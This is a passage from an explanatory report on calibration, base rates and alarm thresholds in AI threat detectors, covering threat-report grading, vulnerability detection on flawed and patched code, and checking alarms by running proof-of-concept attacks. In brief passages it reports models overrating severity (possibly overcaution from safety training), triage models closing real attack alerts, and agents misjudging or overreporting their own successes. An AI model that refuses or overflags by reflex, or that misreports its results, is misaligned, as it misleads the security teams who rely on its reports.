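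Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in the base rate. The earlier detector's alarms were 95% real on a balanced test, but only 15% real where 1% of items are threats. Correcting for that change means subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from the detector's log-odds. No temperature can do this, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never takes a probability from above 50% to below it. The developer needs to shift the log-odds as well as divide them. Estienne and colleagues found that a shift helped models without fine-tuning a great deal but was unnecessary after fine-tuning. Their training and test examples came from the same pool, though, so fine-tuning had already taught the models the right base rates.

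### Why rescaling cannot restore discrimination

Let s be a detector's log-odds that an item is a threat, and let the correction be g(s) = s/T + b, where T is positive and b is any shift. Dividing by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve order, so for any two items

g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂

Therefore, for any threshold t, the items with g(s) > g(t) are the same as those with s > t. The correction neither adds nor removes any available combination of hit rate and false-positive rate, so the ROC curve and the area under it are unchanged.

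Suppose a fine-tuned detector is 97% confident that a tractor is a threat and 90% confident that a tank is. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 lowers these scores to 85% and 75%. The scores may be better calibrated over many cases, but any threshold low enough to flag the tank still flags the tractor. Ranking the tank above the tractor requires something beyond the score, such as another sensor, a second model or further training on tractors.

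Further training can also worsen discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while calibration appears to improve. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its expected calibration error (ECE), it reached near-zero ECE by guessing, with 25% accuracy on four-option questions. Estienne and colleagues point to published calibration methods that improved ECE but worsened the Brier score because they damaged discrimination. They recommend choosing between systems by the Brier score or cross-entropy, which penalize both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

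## Grading cyber threat reports: how the training mix sets the alarm rate

Fine-tuning teaches a model both what each kind of case looks like and how common each answer is. Changing the mix of training examples therefore changes how often the model raises an alarm, even if every example is labeled correctly. A benchmark in which language models grade cyber threat reports shows how large this effect can be. A simple formula can correct for it under certain conditions.

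### Three levels of threat

Security teams share reports of attacks through MISP, the Malware Information Sharing Platform. Each report lists clues, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, and a human expert usually gives it a threat level. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, tested whether language models could assign the level instead. "High" means a credible and urgent threat, such as an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. "Medium" means partial evidence of something serious, and "low" means weak evidence or ordinary malware.

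The data came from 2,005 reports in two public feeds, minus 73 that had no valid level and 310 that were too long. Of the remaining 1,622, about 68% were low, 22% medium and 10% high. Training used 1,136 of these reports, and testing used the other 486, which had the same mix.

Accuracy can be misleading when the mix is this uneven. A program that answers "low" every time is right on 68.3% of the test reports but never finds a serious threat. The researchers therefore relied mainly on macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of a level's hit rate and the share of answers at that level that are right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three levels' F1 scores, so the 47 high reports in the test count as much as the 332 low ones. Always answering "low" gives an F1 of 0.81 for low and zero for the other two levels, for a macro-F1 of 0.271.

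The table shows the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both before and after fine-tuning on equal numbers of reports from each level. All these results use reports rewritten as plain text.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 | 0.704 | 0.267 | 0.574 |
| Command-R+ (111B) | 0.317 | 0.698 | 0.313 | 0.554 |
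| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.315 | 0.675 | 0.277 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.208 | 0.669 | 0.213 | 0.501 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.095 | 0.504 | 0.059 | 0.409 |
| Always "low" | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

### Untuned models overrate severity

Before fine-tuning, all ten models in the study were less accurate than random guessing, which would get one in three reports right. Only two had a better macro-F1 than the program that always answers "low". The models did badly because they often rated low-level reports medium or high. The smallest, Gemma-3-1B, scored almost exactly the same as if it had answered "high" every time.

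Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models overcautious, but they did not test this. Their prompt defined the three levels without saying how common each one was, information that is built into the program that always answers "low". The models' poor scores may therefore result as much from wrong assumptions about the base rate as from an inability to tell the levels apart.

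Other security tasks show a similar tendency. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), every model that ranked software vulnerabilities by urgency overrated them more often than underrated them. But the tendency varies a lot between models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave untuned models 100 security alerts, half of them real. GPT-4o-mini accepted 18 of the 50 false alerts as real, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 4 and caught all 50 real ones. Even Claude's rates would be a problem where real attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts were real, only about 11% of the alerts it accepted would be real. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of malware detection, gives the same warning about its own test set, which is half malware.

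### What the training mix did

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models with LoRA on all 1,136 training reports, in their natural mix. The models then labeled more than 90% of the test reports "low", whatever they contained. Accuracy looked good, but the models missed most of the more serious threats.

The researchers call this overfitting to the most common level, but weak discrimination could also produce it. Suppose a detector only has to separate low reports from the 32% that are medium or high, with its threshold set to minimize errors. It would label about 74% of reports low with a d′ of 1.5, and about 91% with a d′ of 0.6, because its evidence would rarely be strong enough to outweigh the base rate. The study reports only the models' answers, not their probabilities, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

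The researchers then balanced the training set by downsampling. They kept all 111 high reports, picked 111 medium and 111 low ones at random, and discarded the other 803. Llama-3.3-70B's macro-F1 rose to 0.574, the best in the study, and its answers came much closer to the real mix of levels.

This was better than random guessing in the right proportions, which would give an accuracy of about 0.52 and a macro-F1 of 0.33. How much of the improvement came from better discrimination is less clear, because the untuned model may already have ranked the reports fairly well, with thresholds that were too low. Always answering "low" would grade 332 of the 486 reports correctly. Llama-3.3-70B did only slightly better, with about 342, and three of the five tuned models did worse. Wang and colleagues consider the performance too low for practical use.

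Balancing the training set also builds in an assumption about how bad each kind of mistake is. A model trained as if all levels were equally common will choose "high" over "low" whenever the report fits "high" better. In the test set, low reports are seven times as common as high ones. By the formula for the best threshold, this rule is then optimal only if mistaking a high report for a low one is seven times as bad as the opposite mistake. That ratio may be sensible, but it came from the number of reports in each category rather than from a judgement of the harm.

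### Correcting the odds

A model that has learned from a balanced set will also give too much confidence to rare threats, but its probabilities can still be useful after a correction. Let t be the share of threats in the training data and p their share where the model will work. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is a threat are the likelihood ratio L(x) times the odds before anyone looks at it:

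odds in training = L(x) × t / (1 − t)

odds in use = L(x) × p / (1 − p)

If L(x) is the same in both places, dividing the second line by the first removes it:

corrected odds = model's odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [t / (1 − t)]

To correct for the training mix, the developer multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the deployment odds to the training odds. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless items gives an item a 90% chance of being a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. The training odds are 1 to 1, and if 1% of items in deployment are threats, the deployment odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

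The table shows what other levels of confidence become after the same balanced training.

| Model's confidence | Where 10% are threats | Where 1% are threats | Where 0.1% are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A reviewer who sees "90%" can't tell which of these situations applies. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about software that labels an essay "98% AI-generated". That figure is the probability that an AI wrote the essay only if the share of AI essays the software assumes matches the real share.

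The method extends to several levels. The developer multiplies each level's probability by its share of reports in use divided by its share of reports in training, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model with balanced training gives a report 50% for high, 30% for medium and 20% for low, adjusting for the benchmark's real mix changes these to 19%, 26% and 54%, which makes "low" the most likely level.

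Correcting the probabilities makes them better calibrated, but it also brings back many of the "low" answers that balancing had removed for anyone who picks the most likely level. The developer should therefore show the reviewer the corrected probability and set a separate threshold for raising an alarm, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With a threshold of 10%, this report would still raise a high-level alarm.

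### When the correction fails

The formula needs a calibrated model, because any error in the model's odds carries over to the corrected odds. Suppose fine-tuning has doubled a model's log-odds, so that on a balanced test it gives almost 99% to an item whose probability of being a threat is 90%. Where 1% of items are threats, the correction lowers the model's figure to 45%, but the right answer is 8%. A developer should first correct the model's overconfidence using new examples with the training mix, for instance by temperature scaling, and then adjust for the base rate.

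The benchmark suggests another way for the model's odds to be wrong. In the natural training mix, 32% of reports were above "low", but the tuned models rated fewer than 10% above "low". If such a model's odds really did reflect a base rate of 10%, and a developer wanted to use it where half of all reports were above "low", the formula would correct the odds by too little. Using the 32% from the training data, it would multiply them by about 2.1, when the correct factor would be 9. A report with a 50% chance of being above "low" would be given only 19%.

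The share of "low" answers does not prove that this happened. A calibrated model with weak evidence could give most reports a 60% or 70% chance of being low, and so answer "low" nearly every time. Its average probability for "low" would still be about 68%. Checking that average on test reports is a quick way to find out whether the model has learned the base rate of its training data.

The second assumption is that threats and harmless items each look the same in training and in use, though their proportions may differ. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and lists deliberate balancing of the training data among its common causes. Wang and colleagues picked reports at random within each level, which should preserve the assumption on average. But their training and test reports came from the same feeds at the same time.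 If attackers adopt new methods, L(x) changes, and adjusting for the base rate can't correct that.

Some balancing methods break the assumption. SMOTE, a popular one, creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it with two kinds of decision-tree model on ordinary tables of data. Applying the formula after SMOTE did not help. In one comparison, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to the artificial examples changing what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Fitting a new curve from the model's scores to the real outcomes of held-out examples reduced ECE to 0.026.

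Downsampling did more damage to calibration before any correction. Across five datasets, it raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while F1 for the rare class rose slightly, from 0.530 to 0.555, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have approved the change. On the most uneven dataset, where 1.4% of cases were in the rare class, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames this mostly on having only about 50 training examples left, because another balanced sample of that size gave the same result. But that sample had the same artificial mix, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mix from the effect of sample size. A model trained on half positive cases would be far too confident here even with plenty of data.

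### Telling a model the base rate

A developer could state the base rate in the prompt instead of correcting the model's output. People often neglect base rates, as von Felten and colleagues describe, and language models may neglect or exaggerate them.

Laubrock told models what share of texts came from an AI, and some adjusted their answers too little while others adjusted too much. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. The six base models typically multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4. After further training, five of the six multiplied them by between 39 and roughly 56,000, and the sixth stayed at about 3.

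Some of the exaggeration reflects a general inflation of log-odds, since differences between texts also shifted the further-trained models' log-odds more. Naming the human share before the AI share in the sentence cut the factor for the further-trained Gemma 3 4B from about 42,000 to about 270. The effect of the same sentence also varied between texts, so a developer can't undo it by multiplying all of the odds by one number. These models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

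Reasoning can help when the problem is explicit. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemma-4-31B without reasoning ruled out the right hypotheses and found the most likely one, but divided the probability wrongly among those that remained. With reasoning, it calculated the exact answer. On a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the right calculation but made up the results of a simulation it had not run. It got the answer right when it could run code. Real threat reports don't come with a likelihood ratio, so even a model that does the arithmetic perfectly has to judge how much more often a genuine attack would produce such a report than harmless activity would.

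Warning a model about biased judgement isn't enough. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for base-rate neglect and other biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The features meant to trigger a bias shifted the models' answers by 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy was about 4% lower with prompts that discouraged the biases than with prompts that encouraged them. The results combine several biases, so they don't show how much of the problem was base-rate neglect.

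A base rate learned in fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights, where a reviewer can't see it, and it stays the same when conditions change. It can also affect other tasks: *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that fine-tuning on one classification task changed how often models gave each answer on others. But if the learned base rate shifts all the model's log-odds by about the same amount, a developer can measure the shift and correct for it. A base rate stated in the prompt is visible and quick to update, but its effect depends on the model, the wording and the item.

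Training a model on realistic data and also stating the base rate in the prompt could count the base rate twice. Suppose a model has learned from realistic data that 1% of items are threats, and correctly gives an item a 90% chance of being one. If the prompt adds that only 1% of items are threats and the model treats this as new information, its answer drops to about 8%.

Keeping the base rate outside the language model avoids this problem. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, built a medical system in which a language model only turns a patient's words into structured symptoms and puts questions into plain language. A separate program stores how common each disease is, applies Bayes' rule and chooses the next question. The system can be adapted to another population by replacing the stored disease rates, without retraining. In a test with 50 simulated patients, the small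 GPT-5.4-nano with this program ranked the right disease first for 78%, compared with 60% for the full GPT-5.4 alone. The program also had statistics on symptoms from about a million training records, so better use of base rates explains at most part of the difference.

### One classifier, several counts

Changing a model's threshold can change how many cases it appears to find, even when its probabilities stay the same. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used one classifier to count appeals to 19 values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 expert-labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Each value was rare, appearing in about 3% of sentences on average.

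The classifier found 39% too few appeals with the usual threshold of 50%, and 28% too many with the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on a separate set of labelled sentences. F1 doesn't count sentences correctly left unmarked, so it favors a lenient threshold for rare categories. The researchers then chose a threshold for each value that made the classifier mark it as often as the experts had in the separate set. This brought the total within 1% of the experts' and left macro-F1 practically unchanged, at 0.336 instead of 0.335, so two versions of a detector can get nearly the same score and raise very different numbers of alarms.

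The matched thresholds worked because the new sentences had about the same mix as the sentences used to set the thresholds. When Yeste and Rosso checked each of the nine original languages separately, the totals were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, counted 61% to 86% too many appeals to values when prompted with examples, and 54% too few after fine-tuning on the training labels. The threat-report models likewise raised too many alarms before fine-tuning and too few after fine-tuning on the natural mix. Each Gemma result comes from a single run, and appeals to values aren't threats, but the similarity suggests that the problem isn't limited to cybersecurity.

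A badly placed threshold can hide attacks from a security team. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models that review alerts and close the ones they consider false. The models reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but they closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, 12 to 17 disappeared from the analysts' queue. Under a stricter rule, a model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and its risk estimate was below 0.9. For the model that had lost 17 attacks, this recovered 6 of them and added 4.6 false alarms a day.

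## Detectors of software flaws: a moved threshold mistaken for better detection

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take control of a computer. Developers repair it with a patch, which often changes only a line or two, so the repaired code looks almost the same as the flawed code. The repaired code is therefore a natural hard negative, and researchers have collected thousands of pairs of flawed and repaired code. It was unclear from the study of threat reports whether fine-tuning had improved discrimination or only moved the threshold, and these pairs make it much easier to tell which has happened.

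### Why researchers test on pairs

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some networking code used a yes-or-no flag to record whether a data structure was in use. Several parts of the kernel could use the structure at once, and a flag can't count them, so the kernel could free memory that one of them still needed. The patch replaced the flag with a counter. The function that sets the flag looks fine by itself, so a model can find the mistake only by also checking the flag's definition in another file.

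If a detector flags a vulnerable function because the code handles memory in a complicated way, it will flag the repaired version for the same reason. Over many pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, such a detector's hit rate equals its false-positive rate, so its d′ is 0 and its accuracy is 50% at any threshold.

Lowering the threshold of a useless detector greatly raises its F1, the usual score in this field. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that a program that calls everything vulnerable gets an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test. A model that guesses "vulnerable" at random a third of the time gets about 0.4.

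### One model, tuned in opposite directions

Zibaeirad and Vieira built a test called CWE-Trace from 417 Linux kernel flaws and their patches, for a total of 834 samples. Two reviewers checked each sample and removed changes unrelated to security. The researchers tested eight untuned language models. They also used LoRA to fine-tune three models on each of five public collections of labelled code, which gave 15 tuned versions.

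No model, tuned or untuned, did much better than chance. The best overall accuracy was 52.1%, from the untuned CodeLlama. But models with similar accuracy flagged samples at very different rates. On the 314 pairs from before 2025, the untuned DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 96% of both the flawed and the patched samples, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 6% of each.

The table shows how tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's results on the same pairs. MegaVul, VDISC and PrimeVul are three of the five training collections.

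| Version | Flawed code flagged | Patched code flagged | Accuracy | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31% | 32% | 50% | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Tuned on MegaVul | 22% | 22% | 50% | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| Tuned on VDISC | 90% | 93% | 49% | 0.64 | −0.15 | −1.38 |
| Tuned on PrimeVul | 1% | 2% | 49% | 0.02 | −0.31 | 2.17 |

Tuning on VDISC raised the model's hit rate from 31% to 90% and its F1 from 0.38 to 0.64, but left it no better at telling flawed code from repaired code. A developer who looked only at hit rate or F1 would mistake this change for better detection. Tuning on PrimeVul had the opposite effect and produced a model that almost never raises an alarm. Accuracy stayed within about a point of 50% throughout, so neither change was visible in it.

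The d′ values are approximate because the models could decline to answer, which the researchers counted as an error. Some of the patched samples that the table counts as flagged may therefore be ones on which the model gave no verdict. This hardly matters for the untuned model and the VDISC version, which answered at least 99% of the time. The PrimeVul version answered 95.5% of the time and flagged only three of the 314 flawed samples and at most seven of the patched ones. Its d′ of −0.31 is based on at most ten flagged samples, so the true value could easily be zero.

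On 103 newer pairs from 2025, the untuned Llama did discriminate slightly, flagging 36% of the flawed samples and 23% of the patched ones, for a d′ of about 0.37. None of its five tuned versions kept this gap. The gap may have been luck, since it reversed when the researchers told the model which type of flaw to look for.

Such hints could move the threshold as far as training did. A hint cut the share of older flawed samples flagged by Mistral, another untuned model, from 88% to 20%, and the share of patched samples from about 90% to 26%. The criterion rose from −1.2 to 0.7, while d′ stayed slightly below zero.

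Tuning also produced large gains in accuracy that did not reflect better detection. The untuned Qwen3-4B scored only 12%, mostly because it declined to answer. Its tuned versions scored between 40% and 50% because they had learned to give a verdict, but random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test.

The untuned DeepSeek-R1 model in the paper's detection results has 7 billion parameters, and the one the researchers tuned has 32 billion. The paper treats their results as a before-and-after comparison, but a difference between them could come from size as easily as from training.

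Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that tuning shifts the threshold without teaching the model to recognize flaws, which fits the Llama results well. They use "calibration" to mean this shift, not the accuracy of stated confidence. They also conclude that a base model's initial bias towards "safe" or "vulnerable" outweighs any later training. This fits less well, because Llama was moderately biased towards "safe" before tuning and extremely biased towards one answer or the other afterwards, depending on the training collection.

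The proportion of vulnerable examples in the training data may explain part of this. The researchers repeated vulnerable examples to balance their collections. By their figures, about a third of the PrimeVul examples and slightly more than half of the VDISC examples were vulnerable afterward. The best criterion is ln β / d′, so when d′ is close to zero, even a small imbalance justifies giving the more common label nearly every time. But this can't explain all of the results, because Qwen3-4B flagged almost nothing after training on a fourth collection, Devign, which was more than 60% vulnerable after the repetition.

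The models did learn about flaws, but only about the types that VDISC labels. There are five such types, and 15 of the older flawed samples belonged to one of them. After training on VDISC, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1 put the correct type first for a third more of those samples. On all other types, they did no better or slightly worse.

### Unrelated code and patched code

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* how much the choice of harmless examples affects the result. They combined three public collections into two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The harmless examples were patched versions of those functions in one dataset and functions unrelated to the flaws in the other. They then tuned five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training each either to give only a verdict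 or to write out its reasoning first.

The table shows Qwen3-8B after training on flawed and unrelated functions.

| Training | Harmless test items | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated functions | 84% | 23% | 1.76 | −0.13 |
| Verdict only | Patched versions | 97% | 94% | 0.37 | −1.77 |
| Written reasoning | Unrelated functions | 61% | 27% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
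| Written reasoning | Patched versions | 63% | 60% | 0.10 | −0.29 |

The verdict-only model flags nearly all patched code as flawed, even though its d′ of 1.76 makes it look like a fairly good detector. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap". The model has learned what sort of code tends to contain flaws, such as code that copies data into memory, but can't tell whether a particular piece of that code is flawed.

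Written reasoning cut the false positive rate on patched code from 94% to 60%, but it also cut the hit rate from 97% to 63%, and d′ fell. The model had become stricter without getting better at recognizing a repair, although the researchers describe the drop in false positives as greater robustness. Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the researchers renamed variables or added code that never runs, F1 fell by 4 to 7 points in the models that gave only a verdict and by at most slightly more than a point in those that wrote out their reasoning.

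The reasoning may have helped so little partly because of how the researchers produced the training examples. They gave an advanced language model each function, the right answer, the type of flaw and the developer's notes on the fix, and asked it for a step-by-step explanation. The smaller models then had to learn to write such explanations from the code alone. Training on explanations that depend on the developer's notes can teach a model to imitate an analyst's writing without teaching it to find flaws.

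The 97% and 94% are probably too high. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model should catch about the same share in both tests, but this model caught 84% in one and 97% in the other. That would happen if the researchers had separately split each dataset into training and test portions. About 90% of the vulnerable functions in the patched-code test would then have been in the model's training data. A model that remembered a function as vulnerable would also be likely to flag its nearly identical repaired version.

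Results from models trained and tested on the same dataset avoid this problem, but these models still distinguish poorly between flawed and patched code. After verdict-only training on such pairs, Qwen3-8B flagged 72% of the flawed functions and 62% of the patched ones, for a d′ of 0.28. In a further experiment that kept both members of every pair together, its d′ was 0.19 when the two versions were almost identical and 0.73 when the patch had changed the most code. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are harder for any reader to judge, including a human expert.

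The study also has a true before-and-after comparison, because the untuned Qwen3-8B can already reason in writing. Before tuning, it flagged 28% of flawed functions and 25% of patched ones. After training on pairs with written reasoning, it flagged 49% and 43%. F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which the researchers count as a material improvement. But d′ rose only from 0.10 to 0.16, while c fell from 0.63 to 0.10, so nearly all the gain in F1 came from a lower threshold. Training on unrelated functions did improve detection on that easier task, raising d′ from 0.23 to 0.91.

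The relevant figure depends on how the model is used. Most harmless functions in a large program are not near-copies of flawed ones. If 2% of them were, and the verdict-only model behaved as it did in these tests, its overall false-positive rate would be about 24%, barely above its 23% rate on unrelated code. The model could help decide which parts of a program to examine first, but it would be useless for checking whether a repair had worked. In carefully maintained code, where developers have already handled many dangerous operations correctly, hard negatives may make up far more than 2% of harmless functions.

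### Training that did improve discrimination

Larger models and cleaner data have produced better results on paired code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 20,165 functions in seven programming languages, taken from before and after security fixes. Tuning left the small open models near 50% accuracy but raised GPT-4o, a much larger model, from 50% to 59%. The tuned GPT-4o caught 46% of flawed functions and flagged 29% of repaired ones, for a d′ of 0.47.

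The model's accuracy reached 72%, with a d′ of 1.18, when each question also included three labelled examples from the training data. Shu and colleagues consider this the most promising method. But they chose the examples by their similarity to the function being tested, and they split the functions randomly between training and testing, so the most similar training function would often be the other member of the pair, which has the opposite label.

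The untuned models' results support this suspicion. With the examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped to 36% and DeepSeek-Coder's to 39% on a test of 2,026 functions where random guessing would score 50%. Models score that far below chance only if something systematically misleads them, and copying the label of a near-identical function would have this effect. A stronger model could compare the two versions and work out which was the repaired one. An analyst looking for unknown flaws has no labelled version of the same function, so the d′ of 0.47 is the safer estimate of what tuning achieved.

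The same study also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in discrimination. CodeT5P, a much smaller model for code, had an accuracy of 60%, about the same as the tuned GPT-4o without examples. It caught 95% of the flawed functions and flagged 75% of the repaired ones. Its d′ was 1.0, twice GPT-4o's, but its threshold was so low that the model would be very tiresome to use.

Li and colleagues looked at the training data instead. They trained UniXcoder, another small code model, on the popular BigVul dataset. It correctly classified 78% of the functions held back from BigVul, but only 52% of those in BenchVul, a new set of flawed and repaired functions that the researchers checked by hand. On BenchVul, it flagged 91% of the flawed functions and about 87% of the repaired ones.

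BigVul's labels are poor. In 94% of its supposed pairs, the flawed and repaired versions were identical, and earlier researchers judged only a quarter of its labelled fixes valid. Developers often change several functions in the same update, and if a program labels all of them "vulnerable", a model trained on those labels learns to flag harmless code.

Li and colleagues built a cleaner collection, TitanVul, by using language models to check whether each change really repaired a flaw visible within the function. It has 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 58% on functions held back from that collection, but 77% on BenchVul. Training on all the public collections combined, without this check, gave 65%. So fine-tuning can improve discrimination on paired code, and the choice of training data can determine whether a model detects flaws or flags everything.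 A developer who chose between TitanVul and BigVul by testing on held-back data would have picked BigVul.

Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised the score on BenchVul to 87%. This gain is less convincing because BenchVul also contains artificial examples from the same generator, so the model may have partly learned the generator's style.

### A specialized model with fewer false positives

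The strongest published case for specialization is *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), by Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues at SuperIntel, a company that sells specialized models. The paper compares six general models with SuperIntel's Defense-LLM, an open model with 80 billion parameters that the company trained further on examples of attacks and defences. The test used 150 functions in C, Java and Python, and the paper's counts imply that 78 were flawed and 72 harmless.

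| Model | Flaws caught (of 78) | Harmless functions flagged (of 72) | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% | 2.32 | 0.14 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% | 1.86 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% | 1.70 | −0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% | 1.60 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% | 1.37 | −0.58 |
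| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% | 1.09 | −0.11 |

The specialized model has the highest d′, so its low false-positive rate is partly due to better detection, but much of its lead over the Claude and Gemini models comes from its threshold. SuperIntel trained it to answer "harmless" when in doubt. If Claude Opus 4.7 kept its d′ of 1.70 and used the same criterion, its false-positive rate would fall from 36% to about 16%, and its hit rate from 91% to about 76%. The specialized model found two more flaws than Codex 5.3 and produced four fewer false positives, a difference that could easily be chance.

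The study also can't show what specialization did, because Dahiya and colleagues didn't test the open model they started from. That model's false-positive rate might already have been as low as the specialized model's, or lower.

The test differs from the paired ones in ways that affect the numbers. Dahiya and colleagues don't report whether a model could tell a flawed function from its own repaired version, the task that tuned models failed in the other studies. They also counted a flaw as caught only if the model named its exact type, so a model that found a real flaw but chose a neighbouring category got no credit. They ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which may explain why it came last. All the general models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026.

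### Checking an alarm by running an attack

Unlike most other users of threat detectors, software developers can check for a false alarm by trying the attack. An AI agent can write a proof of concept, a small program that exploits the suspected flaw, and run it against a copy of the software to see whether it works. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for attacking web applications, treats finding a possible flaw and proving it as separate tasks. Another reason to separate them, according to the paper, is that an agent cannot reliably judge its own success.

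A separate program should therefore determine whether an attack worked. In *Antiproof* (2026), one agent writes the attack, and a fixed script checks whether the target produced the expected signal. The agent's instructions forbid it to edit the target's source code, guess passwords or use any other measure of success. It may report a flaw as confirmed only if the script finds the signal.

Dahiya and colleagues applied the same idea to five web applications containing 118 known flaws. One type of flaw lets a user read another user's records. To confirm it, the system requests a record while logged in as the attacker and checks that the victim's data appears in the response but not in a normal one.

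When Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a detailed testing procedure and made the final judgement itself, it found 48 of the 118 flaws and made 45 false reports, so about half of its reports were wrong. Claude Code found 83 flaws with the same procedure, and 68 in a version where fixed rules made the final decision. The researchers put the false-positive rate of this last system below 20%, although they also write that its checks cannot produce false positives "by construction". The system used a different model from the Gemini test and also used different tools, so neither the drop in false reports nor the loss of 15 flaws can be attributed to the fixed rules alone.

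A reported flaw can be a false positive even when an attack on it succeeds. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026), AI agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications. The agents set up each application on a local machine, wrote a proof of concept for every flaw and ran it. The researchers examined the results and found many false positives. Some attacks worked only in the test setup, because the agents had missed a setting that protects the real application. Others showed behaviour that wasn't a security problem for that application. The researchers recommend test environments that closely match the real one and a clearer definition of what counts as a flaw.

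Suppose the SuperIntel model examines 10,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed. It would raise about 85 real alarms and 960 false ones. Suppose also that an agent can produce a working attack for 80% of the real flaws.

| False alarms that pass the check | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 85 | 960 | 8% |
| 10% | 68 | 96 | 41% |
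| 1% | 68 | 10 | 88% |

The check can improve the alarms this much because it adds new evidence. A second model reading the same code may well repeat the first model's mistake, but a program's behaviour doesn't depend on how suspicious its code looks. In this example, the check fails to confirm 17 real flaws because the agent couldn't exploit them. A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may need a sequence of steps that the agent didn't think of. A security team that discards every unconfirmed alarm wrongly treats a failed attack as proof of safety, much as a crew might wrongly treat a missing IFF reply as proof of an enemy.

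### Why a vehicle or a person offers no such check

Attacking software is a workable way to test it because anyone with the program can copy it. The tester can isolate the copy and attack it repeatedly, restoring it after each attempt, without hurting anyone. The tester can also trigger the behaviour in question and see the result, such as whether the attacker's account receives the victim's data.

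A soldier can't copy a truck and see what the copy does. Whether the truck is a threat depends on who is in it and what they intend, which a test can't reliably reveal. The soldier can provoke a response, for instance by ordering the driver to stop, but usually gets only one try, and the attempt may warn an enemy or frighten a civilian into driving off. A driver who doesn't stop may not have heard or understood the order, just as the Iranian airliner couldn't receive most of the warnings from USS Vincennes.

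After the vehicle is fired on, the wreck may show whether it carried weapons, but by then a false positive has killed people, and investigators may never reach the site. If nobody can examine the wreck, the detector's mistake may be recorded as a success and later become a training example.

As partial substitutes for running a program, a crew can query an aircraft's transponder, wait to see where the aircraft goes, or look with a different sensor. Each check adds evidence that the original image doesn't contain, but takes time and may expose the crew to attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute for such checks.

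The difference also affects how well developers can measure a detector's performance. A working attack proves that a flaw is real even if the code was labelled safe, so it can expose errors in a training or test set. Labels on most images of vehicles and people can be checked only against another person's judgement of the same image.

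## Image models adapted to recognize military targets

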